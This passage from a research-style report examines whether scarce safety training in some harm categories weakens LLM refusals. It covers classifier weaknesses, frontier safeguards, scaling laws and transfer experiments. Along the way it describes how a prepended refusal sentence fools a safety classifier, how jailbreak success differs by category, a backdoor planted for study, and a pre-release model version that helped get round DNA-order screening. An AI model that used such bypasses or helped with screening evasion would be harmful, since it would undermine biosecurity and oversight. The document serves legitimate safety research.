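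WildGuard, a classifier trained on this collection, has a matching weakness. Feng and colleagues added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers, and WildGuard switched its classification from harmful to harmless for 38 per cent of them. When the added sentence was not a refusal, such as a remark about the capital of France, the classification switched less than 1 per cent of the time.

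Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 added synthetic safe answers that explain the harm, offer other help or steer the conversation elsewhere. Refusal sentences caused errors in two classifiers trained on Aegis2 or a dataset derived from it only about 5 per cent of the time, close to the rate for neutral sentences. The classifiers differ in other respects too, so the added variety may not fully explain the low error rate.

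Safety data can also lack variety in phrasing. Xie and colleagues point out that every harmful prompt in AdvBench, one of the earlier test sets, is a command. A model can respond differently when the same request is phrased as a question, so a hundred commands about fraud may cover a narrower range of cases than thirty requests phrased in different ways.

A small number of safety examples can, however, have a large effect. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 open models on 2,000 examples, 200 of which concerned safety. It took the 200 from Anthropic's red-team data but selected them to cover that dataset's categories of harmful content, so the training set didn't have to be as uneven as its source. When the target answers in the safety examples were ordinary refusals, the four models with detailed results complied with between 0 and 4 per cent of XSTest's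 harmful prompts after training.

Those prompts are short and make their purpose obvious, so the result shows how little data a model needs to refuse plain requests. It doesn't show how reliably the model would refuse under a jailbreak, where the gaps between categories are largest.

### Unequal penalties in a reward model

A reward model can encourage refusal more strongly in one category than another, even when both have the same number of examples. For example, it might give 1 point to a refusal of any harmful request, −3 to a hateful answer and −1 to an answer that leaks private data. Refusing instead of answering then gains 4 points for hate but only 2 for private data, so reinforcement learning pushes the model harder towards refusing hate.

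Harandizadeh and colleagues looked for this sort of difference in Anthropic's red-team data, which includes a harmlessness score for each conversation. The score is the lowest that Anthropic's preference model gave to any of the assistant's turns. The type of model under attack also affects these scores, so the researchers compared only the attacks that the workers rated as fully successful. The preference model scored those involving information hazards as less harmful than those involving malicious uses or hate.

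This comparison included at most 309 conversations about information hazards, and the scores varied widely, so the researchers tried a second method. They trained a regression model to predict the harmlessness score from the text of a conversation, then applied it to 667 harmful prompts from another test set, Do-Not-Answer. Information hazards again scored as the least harmful. A weakness of this method is that the model was trained on whole conversations, including the assistant's replies, but was used to score prompts alone.

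In September 2023, Harandizadeh and colleagues gave the same 667 prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, ChatGLM and Vicuna. Most responses to malicious or hateful prompts were refusals or rebuttals. The models were less strict about information hazards, where jailbreaks were also more successful.

Information hazards had fewer conversations, milder penalties and weaker refusals, as the causal claim would predict. But the evidence linking the three is thin. Of the five models, only Llama 2 is known to have had this red-team data in its safety training, and Vicuna had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. If models with such different training share a weakness, the cause may be something they have in common, such as a widespread view that leaking an address is less serious than explaining how to make a bomb. Labellers who hold that view would produce milder penalties even with plenty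 of examples. The models are also long out of date, and the result is now mainly useful for illustrating how unequal weights can enter training unnoticed.

### Categories with safeguards of their own

At the leading companies, the visible differences between categories are mostly in the protection around the model, much of which follows from published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies it examines use capability thresholds. Once tests suggest that a model could give serious help with a specified harm, the company has to strengthen its safeguards. A harm without a threshold can't trigger this process, although a company may still choose to protect against it.

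The industry has concentrated its specialised methods on a short list of harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has written about safeguards for three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerously autonomous AI systems. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classifies safeguards for biological misuse alone.

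GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the most recent survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, in August 2026. The survey describes five practices. Developers filter dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from, then train the resulting model to behave safely. They monitor use and restrict access. Before release, they run evaluations to help decide the conditions for release and the safeguards the model needs.

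Unlike the other practices, filtering can leave the model without the knowledge it would need to answer, so a developer can guard against a category of harm without adding refusal examples. GovAI's survey covers weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which shows where developers and researchers see a need for special methods. It doesn't show that fraud or self-harm gets little refusal training, since a survey of extreme misuse would leave those out anyway.

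Anthropic's recent models show how reaching a capability threshold leads to safeguards. Because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, it released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Vetted users at first got looser access only for the life sciences, with a cybersecurity programme to follow.

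The cybersecurity safeguards also show that a developer can guard against one category of harm more heavily by accepting more false alarms. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable in this field, Anthropic gave its classifiers a wider safety margin, knowing that they would block some legitimate work. It made an exception for finding vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5.1 allows for everyone, so strictness varies even within the category.

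Such a classifier can have a large effect. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed far worse on cyber tasks with its classifiers than without them, and only about as well as Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests in its place. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, lists all the topics these classifiers flagged: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's commercial position, so even the choice of topics for dedicated classifiers doesn't depend only on harm to the public.

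OpenAI has made similar choices. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models as highly capable in two areas, cybersecurity and the combined field of biology and chemistry. For sensitive domains, OpenAI added classifiers to the two larger models, Sol and Terra, that read the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry harmless requests that get blocked on a weaker model. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for trusted users.

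It also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on A100-equivalent graphics processors, or about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This total isn't broken down by category, so it can't be used to compare the effort spent on biology with the effort spent on cyberattacks.

The priorities had changed little by autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has separate capability assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model for life-science research, has separate sections on biological and chemical safeguards and on access for trusted users.

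Timm and colleagues likewise name biological weapons and offensive cybersecurity as the areas where developers have put the most work into safeguards. This judgement is about the industry as a whole, and it doesn't fit well with their own tests, in which Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were hard to break on biology but easy to break on cyberattacks. Perhaps the developers of these two models put less work into cybersecurity than their competitors did. It's also possible that the same effort gives less protection there, in which case effort alone wouldn't explain the gap.

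### Protection for everyday harms

Categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content depend more on the model's own training, but developers still give them attention. Anthropic tests child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and election integrity separately. On claude.ai, it also gives the model standing safety instructions, which improved its handling of harmful requests in general. OpenAI applies tighter limits on sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. These limits restrict access much as the biology ones do, but they are based on age instead of professional credentials.

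OpenAI's tests of these categories are fairly small. For each category, OpenAI publishes the share of responses that don't break its policy, measured on the model without the surrounding safeguards. The test cases come from difficult real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Given the decimals in the published scores, the gore test must have at least 65 cases and the extremism test at least 53.

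The GPT-5.6 models scored about the same as their predecessors except on gore, where the score fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.585 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model. If the test has exactly 65 cases, GPT-5.5 gave 52 acceptable responses, Sol 46 and Luna 38. Chance could easily explain Sol's drop but is less likely to explain Luna's. When the score falls in one category and not in the others, that category may have received less attention in training, but some other change in training could have the same effect.

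OpenAI also tests everyday harms by simulation. It takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new version of the last reply, and labels the results automatically. From this it estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. Random sampling mostly finds common failures, while expert attackers look for rare, dangerous ones. A developer can therefore put most of its expert time into biology and still collect far more test data about harassment.

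### Training data behind the leading models

The training data descriptions for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 don't give the number of safety examples for any harm category, or the weights assigned to them. OpenAI lists public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. It also says it uses classifiers to help keep harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the data. Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then trained the model further to align it with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Crowdworkers helped by choosing between answers and attacking the model.

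Developers also vary widely in what they share about their safeguards and monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay about an earlier generation of models, credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with reasonable outlines of their protection against biological misuse. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report contained almost nothing about them. Feng and colleagues note that the makers of two separate safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, haven't disclosed the distribution of the classifiers' training data.

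Premise 2 is therefore well supported for classifiers, access limits, and examples in some public datasets, but it remains a plausible guess for the examples and weights inside leading models. This gap matters because the causal claim is largely about what happens inside the model, while the best-documented differences are outside it.

Testers occasionally get to test a model without its classifiers. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, access to several versions with different safeguards. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to get round the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that the versions with full safeguards refused every request. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only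 2.1 per cent of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

In some cases the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. That reduces the immediate risk, but a user could apply the same method to a dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

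Biology has the most elaborate protection of any category, yet for a time the model almost never refused this task on its own. A test of the finished product would still have shown a perfect score. OpenAI fixed this quickly, which suggests that targeted work can strengthen refusals in a single area, though the fix may have involved new training examples, different instructions or something else. The weakness would have mattered because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers and developers sometimes switch them off for trusted users, which leaves only the model's own refusals.

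## Why a category with less training data should fail more often

A model should make more mistakes on a kind of request that was rare in its training data. Premise 3 of the causal claim depends on this, and machine-learning theory largely supports it. But nearly all of that theory is about classifiers, programs that assign inputs such as photographs or reviews to a fixed set of labels. Refusing is a similar task, because the model must either answer each request or turn it down. Whether a given result applies to refusal depends on what exactly is scarce in training.

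### Subgroups and classes

A model should refuse harmful requests about both fraud and biological weapons, so these categories are subgroups of one class, "refuse". The other class is "comply". Researchers often define such a subgroup by combining a label with an attribute, as in *Mind the GAP* (2024). Here the label is "refuse" and the attribute is the topic.

A shortage of one class can be far more damaging than a shortage of one subgroup within a class. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones after removing 90 per cent of the negative reviews from the training set. It misclassified 2.86 per cent of positive reviews and 70.78 per cent of negative ones. When a review was hard to classify, "positive" was the safer guess because it was nearly always the right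 answer in training. A model trained on few biology examples may fail to recognise a dangerous biology request, but it has no similar reason to guess "fraud", because it is choosing whether to refuse the request, not which category of harm it belongs to.

*Change is Hard* (2023) sets out four basic ways in which training data can misrepresent the cases a model will meet. All four can occur in refusal training:

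| Problem | Example in refusal training | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Far more refusals than helpful answers | Refusing too much on every topic |
| Attribute imbalance | Many fraud requests to refuse, few biology requests | Missing some harmful biology requests |
| Attribute generalisation | No biology requests at all | Relying entirely on what other topics taught the model |
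| Spurious correlation | Biology questions that appear only with refusals | Refusing harmless biology questions |

Premise 3 is about attribute imbalance, with a missing category as the extreme case. Developers can easily change the class balance by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data the same. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49 to 10.6 per cent, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem.

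Testing premise 3 by only adding biology refusals would run into the same difficulty. The model might refuse more biology requests because it had learned about biology or had become more willing to refuse everything. Swapping biology refusals for refusals on other topics, while keeping the total constant, avoids this problem.

### A law for the error in each group

The most useful result for premise 3 comes from Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*. They model the error on a group $g$ as

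$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from that group and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast more data reduces the error.

Only examples from the group itself can reduce the own-data term, $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p}$. The pooled-data term, $\tau_g^2 n^{-q}$, shrinks with examples from any group. The floor, $\delta_g$, is the error that remains however much data there is, for instance because some requests are ambiguous. The law assumes that each group has some minimum number of examples.

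If each group has a separate model, only the group's own data can help, and the pooled-data term vanishes. If the groups make no difference to the task, the own-data term vanishes. Rolf and colleagues also work through an intermediate case, a linear model whose features have the same effect in every group but whose baseline differs from group to group. Examples from all groups help to estimate the effect of the features, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its baseline, so estimating the baseline adds an error proportional to $1/n_g$.

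Refusal plausibly has both parts. Signs of bad intent, such as a wish to avoid getting caught, look much the same in fraud and in biology, so examples from either could teach a model to recognize them. The line between allowed and forbidden answers is more like the baseline, because a developer can be much stricter about pathogens than about car theft. Car-theft examples can't teach the model where the biology line is, however many there are.

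Suppose that $p$ is 0.5 and that one category has 10,000 examples and another has 100. The error from the own-data term depends on the coefficient $\sigma_g^2$:

| Own-data coefficient | 10,000 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 2% |

The rarer category has ten times the own-data error in both rows, but the gap in total error depends on the coefficient. If the pooled-data term and the floor together add 3 points in every case, the totals are 5 and 23 per cent with the larger coefficient, a gap that any decent test would find. With the smaller one, they are 3.2 and 5 per cent. A tester would need about 1,900 requests in each category for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, far more than most benchmarks have. Nobody has measured the coefficient for refusal, so a hundredfold difference in training data could produce a gap that is obvious or one that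 is very hard to detect.

The law also has steeply diminishing returns. With the coefficient of 2, another 100 examples would cut the rare category's own-data error from 20 to about 14 per cent, but would lower the common category's by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Differences in training data should therefore matter most where some category has very little. If a developer had 100,000 examples in one category and 10,000 in another, the difference in data would produce an error gap of less than 1.5 percentage points.

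### What the fitted curves looked like

Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets, each split into two groups. They varied each group's share of a training set of fixed size, retrained the model each time and measured its error on both groups. They then added runs at other training set sizes and fitted the law to the results, letting the exponents differ between groups.

The group's own data mattered most in a set of photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes. The groups were animals and vehicles, and the model had to classify each picture by whether its subject moves by air or by land. The fitted own-data exponents were 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles. The pooled-data terms were practically zero, since pictures of cars don't help the model much to tell a bird from a horse. With these values, the error on animals falls from about 20 per cent with 500 animal pictures to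 about 5 per cent with 10,000, however many vehicle pictures the model was trained on.

Book reviews gave nearly the opposite result. The model predicted a rating of one to five stars from a review's text, and the groups were history and fantasy. In the fit for history, going from 2,500 to 25,000 history reviews lowers the own-data term by about 0.002 stars, while going from 5,000 to 50,000 reviews of both kinds lowers the pooled-data term by about 0.15 stars. Readers presumably praise and complain in much the same words whatever the genre. Pooled data also dominated in a census dataset and one on online courses. In a set of skin-lesion images, pooled data helped with younger patients, but data from younger patients did little for the older group.

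Openly harmful requests may be more like the book reviews, and disguised ones more like the photographs. A model can learn to refuse a plainly worded request for help with one crime from examples of other crimes. It probably needs examples from biology to see what is wrong with an innocent-looking question about ordering DNA. If so, the own-data coefficient is larger for disguised requests, and a category with little training data could pass a simple test but fail under a jailbreak. This would fit the earlier finding that 200 safety examples can be enough for openly harmful requests.

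In these experiments, the error over the whole population stayed fairly flat across a wide range of allocations, while the errors of the separate groups could change considerably. So an average refusal rate would be a poor way to detect the effect of allocation when testing premise 3.

The fitted parameter values are not very reliable. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different values can fit the same results. They drew ten random pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to estimate the best share of one genre in a new training set of 40,000. The estimates ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent.

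The law can also be wrong in implying that more data never hurts. Removing one study from the skin-lesion training set improved results on the other studies. The chance that the model rated a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though the removed study had supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images, all of benign lesions. A harm category that contains only refusals is one-sided in the same way, and adding more of them could teach the model to react to the topic instead of the harm.

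### When a group's own examples matter

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict how much a subgroup's own training data matters. They fine-tuned pretrained models on mixtures in which the subgroup's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, while the total amount of data stayed the same. The real datasets were chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, and online comments that the model had to label as toxic or not.

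Raising a subgroup's share of the training data from none to all of it improved accuracy on that subgroup by 0 to about 14 points. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data left out that source.

Extra data did not consistently help more with subgroups that were rare in the earlier training, or with those on which the model initially performed poorly. This casts doubt on repairing a weak harm category simply by adding examples to it.

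The distance between two subgroups in the model's internal representation did predict the benefit. This representation is the set of numbers into which the model converts an input before deciding. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Red and green digits have nearly the same representation in the part of the model that decides, so a model trained on one colour can also sort the other. Digits below five and digits above five lie further apart, and accuracy on either group drops sharply when its share of the training data falls.

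They also prove a limited version of the idea. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between two subgroups with the same correct label, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (no overlap). Take two versions of a model that share one representation and differ only in a last layer trained on different allocations. Their accuracies on either subgroup can then differ by at most

$$2\varepsilon + |\text{difference in overall accuracy}|$$

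With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and overall accuracies 1 point apart, that is at most 5 points. The theorem guarantees that the split between two harm categories can't matter much if they lie close together, but if they lie far apart, the split may or may not matter. Language models can surely tell fraud from biology by vocabulary alone, so these categories are probably far apart, in which case the theorem doesn't limit the effect of the split.

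The correlation across real datasets suggests that allocation would then make a difference. There is also some causal evidence. Training a model so that its subgroups were about 13 per cent closer together reduced the effect of allocation, but only from a slope of 0.01 to 0.00. All of these tasks had two possible answers, and most of the effects were modest. Alloula and colleagues leave the data mixtures of large language models to future work.

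### Near-copies and the effective number of examples

So far, every example has counted equally. But the ten-thousandth request for a phishing email probably resembles one of the first thousand, and the model learns little from it. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, turn this into a formula. They imagine a class as containing $N$ distinct prototypes. Each new example either falls entirely inside the territory that earlier examples already cover or adds one unit of new territory. If the earlier examples cover $E_{n-1}$ units, the chance that the next one is redundant is $E_{n-1}/N$, so

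$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

$E_n$ is the effective number of examples. The first example adds 1 to it, the next adds $\beta$, the one after that adds $\beta^2$, and so on towards the limit $N$, which is the number of prototypes. With $\beta = 0.999$, $N$ is 1,000. A category with 10,000 examples then has an effective number of almost 1,000, and a category with 100 examples has about 95. The larger category has 100 times as many examples, but its effective number is only about 10.5 times as large.

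Cui and colleagues built the formula for classes, but the reasoning about overlap doesn't involve labels, so it works equally well for subgroups. They use the same $\beta$ for every class in a dataset because it is hard to estimate for each class separately. For harm categories, that simplification could be badly wrong. Suppose that fraud has 10,000 prototypes and a narrow category, such as making one particular poison, has 100. Then 10,000 fraud examples cover about 63 per cent of fraud, and 100 poison examples cover the same share of the poison category, even though fraud has a hundred times as much training data.

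The experiments give this reading some support. Cui and colleagues used the formula to weight the training loss and found that a high $\beta$ worked best on pictures sorted into 10 broad classes, while a lower one was usually better with 100 narrow classes, which should have fewer prototypes each. With 10 classes, the error rose from 6.61 per cent when each class had the same number of pictures to 34.32 per cent when the largest had 200 times as many as the smallest. Not all of that increase comes from imbalance, because they created the imbalance by deleting pictures, which cut the total from 50,000 to about 11,200. The experiments also tested imbalance between picture classes, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same for harm categories.

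### Margins for rare classes

A classifier gives every possible label a score. The margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any wrong one, so a wide margin means that the example would have to change a lot before the model got it wrong. For a model that classifies all its training examples correctly, Cao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error for class $j$:

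$$\text{error}_j \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma_j}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_j}} + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n_j}}$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the smallest margin among the $n_j$ training examples of the class, $n$ is the size of the whole training set, and $C$ measures how complex the model is. At the same margin, this limit is ten times higher for a class with 100 examples than for one with 10,000, which matches the exponent of 0.5 in the earlier example. The actual error may be much lower than the limit.

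With two classes, moving the boundary away from one brings it closer to the other, so the two margins have a fixed sum. Leaving out the smaller term and the common factor $C$, the best position minimises

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives margins proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. If the common class has 10,000 examples and the rare class has 100, the rare class's margin should be $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times as wide. If the margins add up to 1, the rare class gets about 0.76 and the common class about 0.24. Compared with an even split, the rare class's part of the expression drops from 0.20 to 0.13 and the common class's part rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Under a more optimistic assumption about how quickly models learn, the exponent becomes −1/3 and the ratio becomes 4.6.

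Requests about fraud and biological weapons lie on the same side of the boundary, so this trade-off does not exist between them. Making a model readier to refuse widens the margin for both and narrows it for the harmless requests on the other side. In refusal training, the formula therefore applies to a harm category and the legitimate requests that resemble it. If harmful biology requests are scarce and harmless biology questions are plentiful, the best boundary lies nearer to the harmless ones, and the model will refuse some of them.

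The limit on the error carries over to subgroups of a class. Its proof assumes that the training examples of a class are drawn independently from the same source as the test cases, and this could also be true of a subgroup. A harm category with few training examples would need a wider margin to get the same guarantee.

### Attackers don't draw at random

The guarantee fails if users' requests come from a different source than the training examples, and jailbreakers deliberately write requests unlike those examples. The prototype model has the same weakness because its number of prototypes is fixed, while every new style of attack adds some that no training example covers. A model trained on many ordinary fraud requests could therefore still be poorly defended against fraud requests written in a new style.

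An attacker can also keep trying until a request succeeds. In the example with error rates of 2 and 20 per cent, an attacker choosing requests at random would need 50 attempts on average in the well-covered category and five in the neglected one.

This gives a rough way to check whether the amount of training data could account for AISI's thirty-fold gap in attack time between biology and other harms. If effort rises in proportion to $1/\text{error}$, and the error comes entirely from an own-data term with an exponent of 0.5, biology would need $30^2 = 900$ times as many examples. The 7.2-fold difference between risk types in Anthropic's public red-team data would produce a gap of only about 2.7 times. The calculation isn't conclusive, because experts don't search at random and the true exponent could be higher, but it makes it unlikely that the number of examples alone explains a gap as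 large as AISI's. Better examples, dedicated classifiers or other differences between the categories would have to account for much of the difference.

Language models also differ from the classifiers in these studies because they are trained on text about scams, poisons and pathogens before any safety training begins. If refusal training mostly teaches a model to act on what it learned from that text, a few examples per category might be enough, and the own-data coefficient would be small. On the other hand, a language model can start with a refusal and then help anyway, so it can fail in more ways than a two-way label allows for.

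### Curves measured on refusal

The closest thing to an error curve for refusal is in *When Do Model Internals Help?* by Guan, Chen and Pan (2026). They trained the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on different numbers of preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with 19 harm categories. They used both the full dataset and a filtered subset in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe answer. They then attacked the model with prompts designed to suppress the usual language of refusal. Before this training, the attack succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time.

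| Preference pairs | Attack success, full data | Attack success, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (full) or 5,406 (filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | |

More data lowered the attack success rate in both columns, as the theory predicts, but the shape of the decline fits the theory less well. A power law falls fastest at the start, whereas the first few hundred pairs from the full dataset had almost no effect. From 1,000 pairs to 63,094, the attack success rate fell with an average exponent of about 0.28, so halving it takes about twelve times as much data. The filtered results don't follow a single power law.

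The slow start may be partly due to the training recipe. Guan and colleagues went through each dataset twice and updated the model about once every 256 pairs, which makes about two updates with 100 pairs and nearly 500 with 63,094. They acknowledge that the larger datasets also brought more optimisation, so the curve mixes the effects of more examples and longer training.

The difference between the columns is more striking than the trend within either. The 5,406 filtered pairs did far better than the full dataset of 63,094. A pair in which both answers are unsafe can only teach the model to prefer the less harmful one, which may be why the rest of the data added so little. Some of the improvement came from refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones, as over-refusal on XSTest rose from an already high 47.6 per cent to 69.2 per cent with the filtered pairs. Increased over-refusal doesn't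 explain the results for the larger Llama 3.1-8B, where attack success was 0 per cent with the filtered pairs and 12.5 per cent with the full dataset, and over-refusal was slightly lower than before training.

Careful selection doesn't always help. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares equally large sets of adversarial prompts, including one chosen for difficulty and one chosen at random. All of them reduced the attack success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters from 11.5 per cent to between 2.1 and 3.1 per cent. They also raised refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks from about 20 per cent to between 74 and 84 per cent, so the choice of prompts may have had little room to matter. This result is compatible with that of Guan and colleagues, because their filtering changed what the model learned from each pair about the right answer, while here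 only the choice of prompts differed.

The content of the training answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested sets of 256 to 2,048 safety examples. At every size, models trained on explanations of why a request is harmful wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements. Requests in two categories with the same number of examples could easily be refused differently if one category had better answers.

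None of these experiments can separate the term for a category's own data ($n_g$) from the term for the pooled data ($n$). Guan and colleagues increased the data for all harm categories together, so their curve shows the effect of $n$ and not of $n_g$. They also ran each of the larger settings only once and used attacks that didn't adapt to the model.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) notes that alignment has no equivalent of the laws that predict a model's general performance from its size and data, and proposes a separate law for each type of risk. These laws would instead describe how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes as models grow, for broad risks such as jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The first measurements suggest that risks differ. For a model ten times as large, the training needed to correct false answers stayed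 about the same, while the training needed to correct risky attitudes the model expressed about itself roughly tripled.

One of Canale's tests comes close to isolating the effect of a category's own training data in a language model. Canale planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in models of five sizes. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour, but when it didn't, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. This is an extreme case, because an arbitrary trigger has nothing in common with ordinary requests, whereas requests for help with scams and with weapons have a good deal in common.

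## Whether refusal learned in one category carries over to others

Premise 4 of the causal claim is that transfer between harm categories (the pooled-data term in the error law) is too weak to cancel the effect of neglecting a category in training. Researchers can test this by leaving a category out of training and then measuring how often the model refuses requests in it. Several teams have done so, mostly with small open models.

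These tests need harmless requests as well, because a model that refuses more in the missing category may simply be refusing more of everything.

### Training on politics alone

In *Safety for Whom?*, the study of political manipulation, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 requests for propaganda, targeted persuasion and the like, each paired with a refusal. The model wrote the refusals itself after an added instruction to refuse, and a classifier checked that each answer really was a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 19.88 per cent of the prompts produced no usable refusal. Dropping them could have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried with firmer instructions until only 0.20 per cent were left. Training on the fuller set had these effects:

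| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful political prompts | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers on three general harm tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusal of XSTest's safe prompts | 2% | 74% |

The middle row looks fatal to premise 4, but the model also went from refusing 5 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts to refusing 185.

A calculation from signal detection theory helps to separate caution from recognition. Suppose that the model gives every request a danger score and refuses if the score is above some threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

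$$d = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering the threshold raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d$ unchanged. Better recognition of harm raises $d$. The table applies this to Qwen3-8B and adds the published results of ThinkSafe, an earlier recipe that trained the same model on many kinds of harmful prompt.

| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Separation $d$ |
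|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 2.0% | 2.7 |
| Political prompts only | 99.9% | 74.0% | 2.3 |
| General harmful prompts (ThinkSafe) | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.8 |

Political training did not improve the separation, and the small drop may be noise, so a lower threshold could explain the entire gain on the general tests. ThinkSafe improved the separation considerably. The two recipes also differ in training length and refusal filter, and real danger scores may not follow a bell curve, so the contrast between the recipes is more informative than the exact values.

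*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that when a model learns to refuse one prompt, it also becomes more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly. Harmful prompts resemble one another, so refusal spreads among them, but it also spreads to some harmless prompts that the model represents similarly. In the paper's experiment with a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10 per cent during the early and middle phases of fine-tuning.

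Some of this similarity lies in the wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) takes harmful training prompts and removes the openly harmful words. In an invented example, "Write a leaflet for first-time voters that gives the wrong polling date" becomes "Write a leaflet for first-time voters". The model can learn to associate this harmless remainder with refusing. In the experiments, the harmless requests that models refused were closer to such remainders in the models' internal representations than the harmless requests they accepted were.

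Training on harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts can correct much of this. In the political study, the researchers added about 5,000 requests that kept the topic of a harmful training prompt but changed what the user wanted. On 1,539 new pairs, refusal of the harmless requests fell from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent. By the same calculation, the separation rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and not merely more permissive.

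The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In another comparison, replacing answers from an outside dataset with ones Qwen3-8B had written itself cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.20 to 5.20 per cent, though unsafe answers rose modestly elsewhere.

All the pairs were political, so they show that a model can learn which requests to refuse within a topic it trains on. Testing whether that skill transfers would require pairs from a topic left out of training.

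### Unequal protection against hate speech

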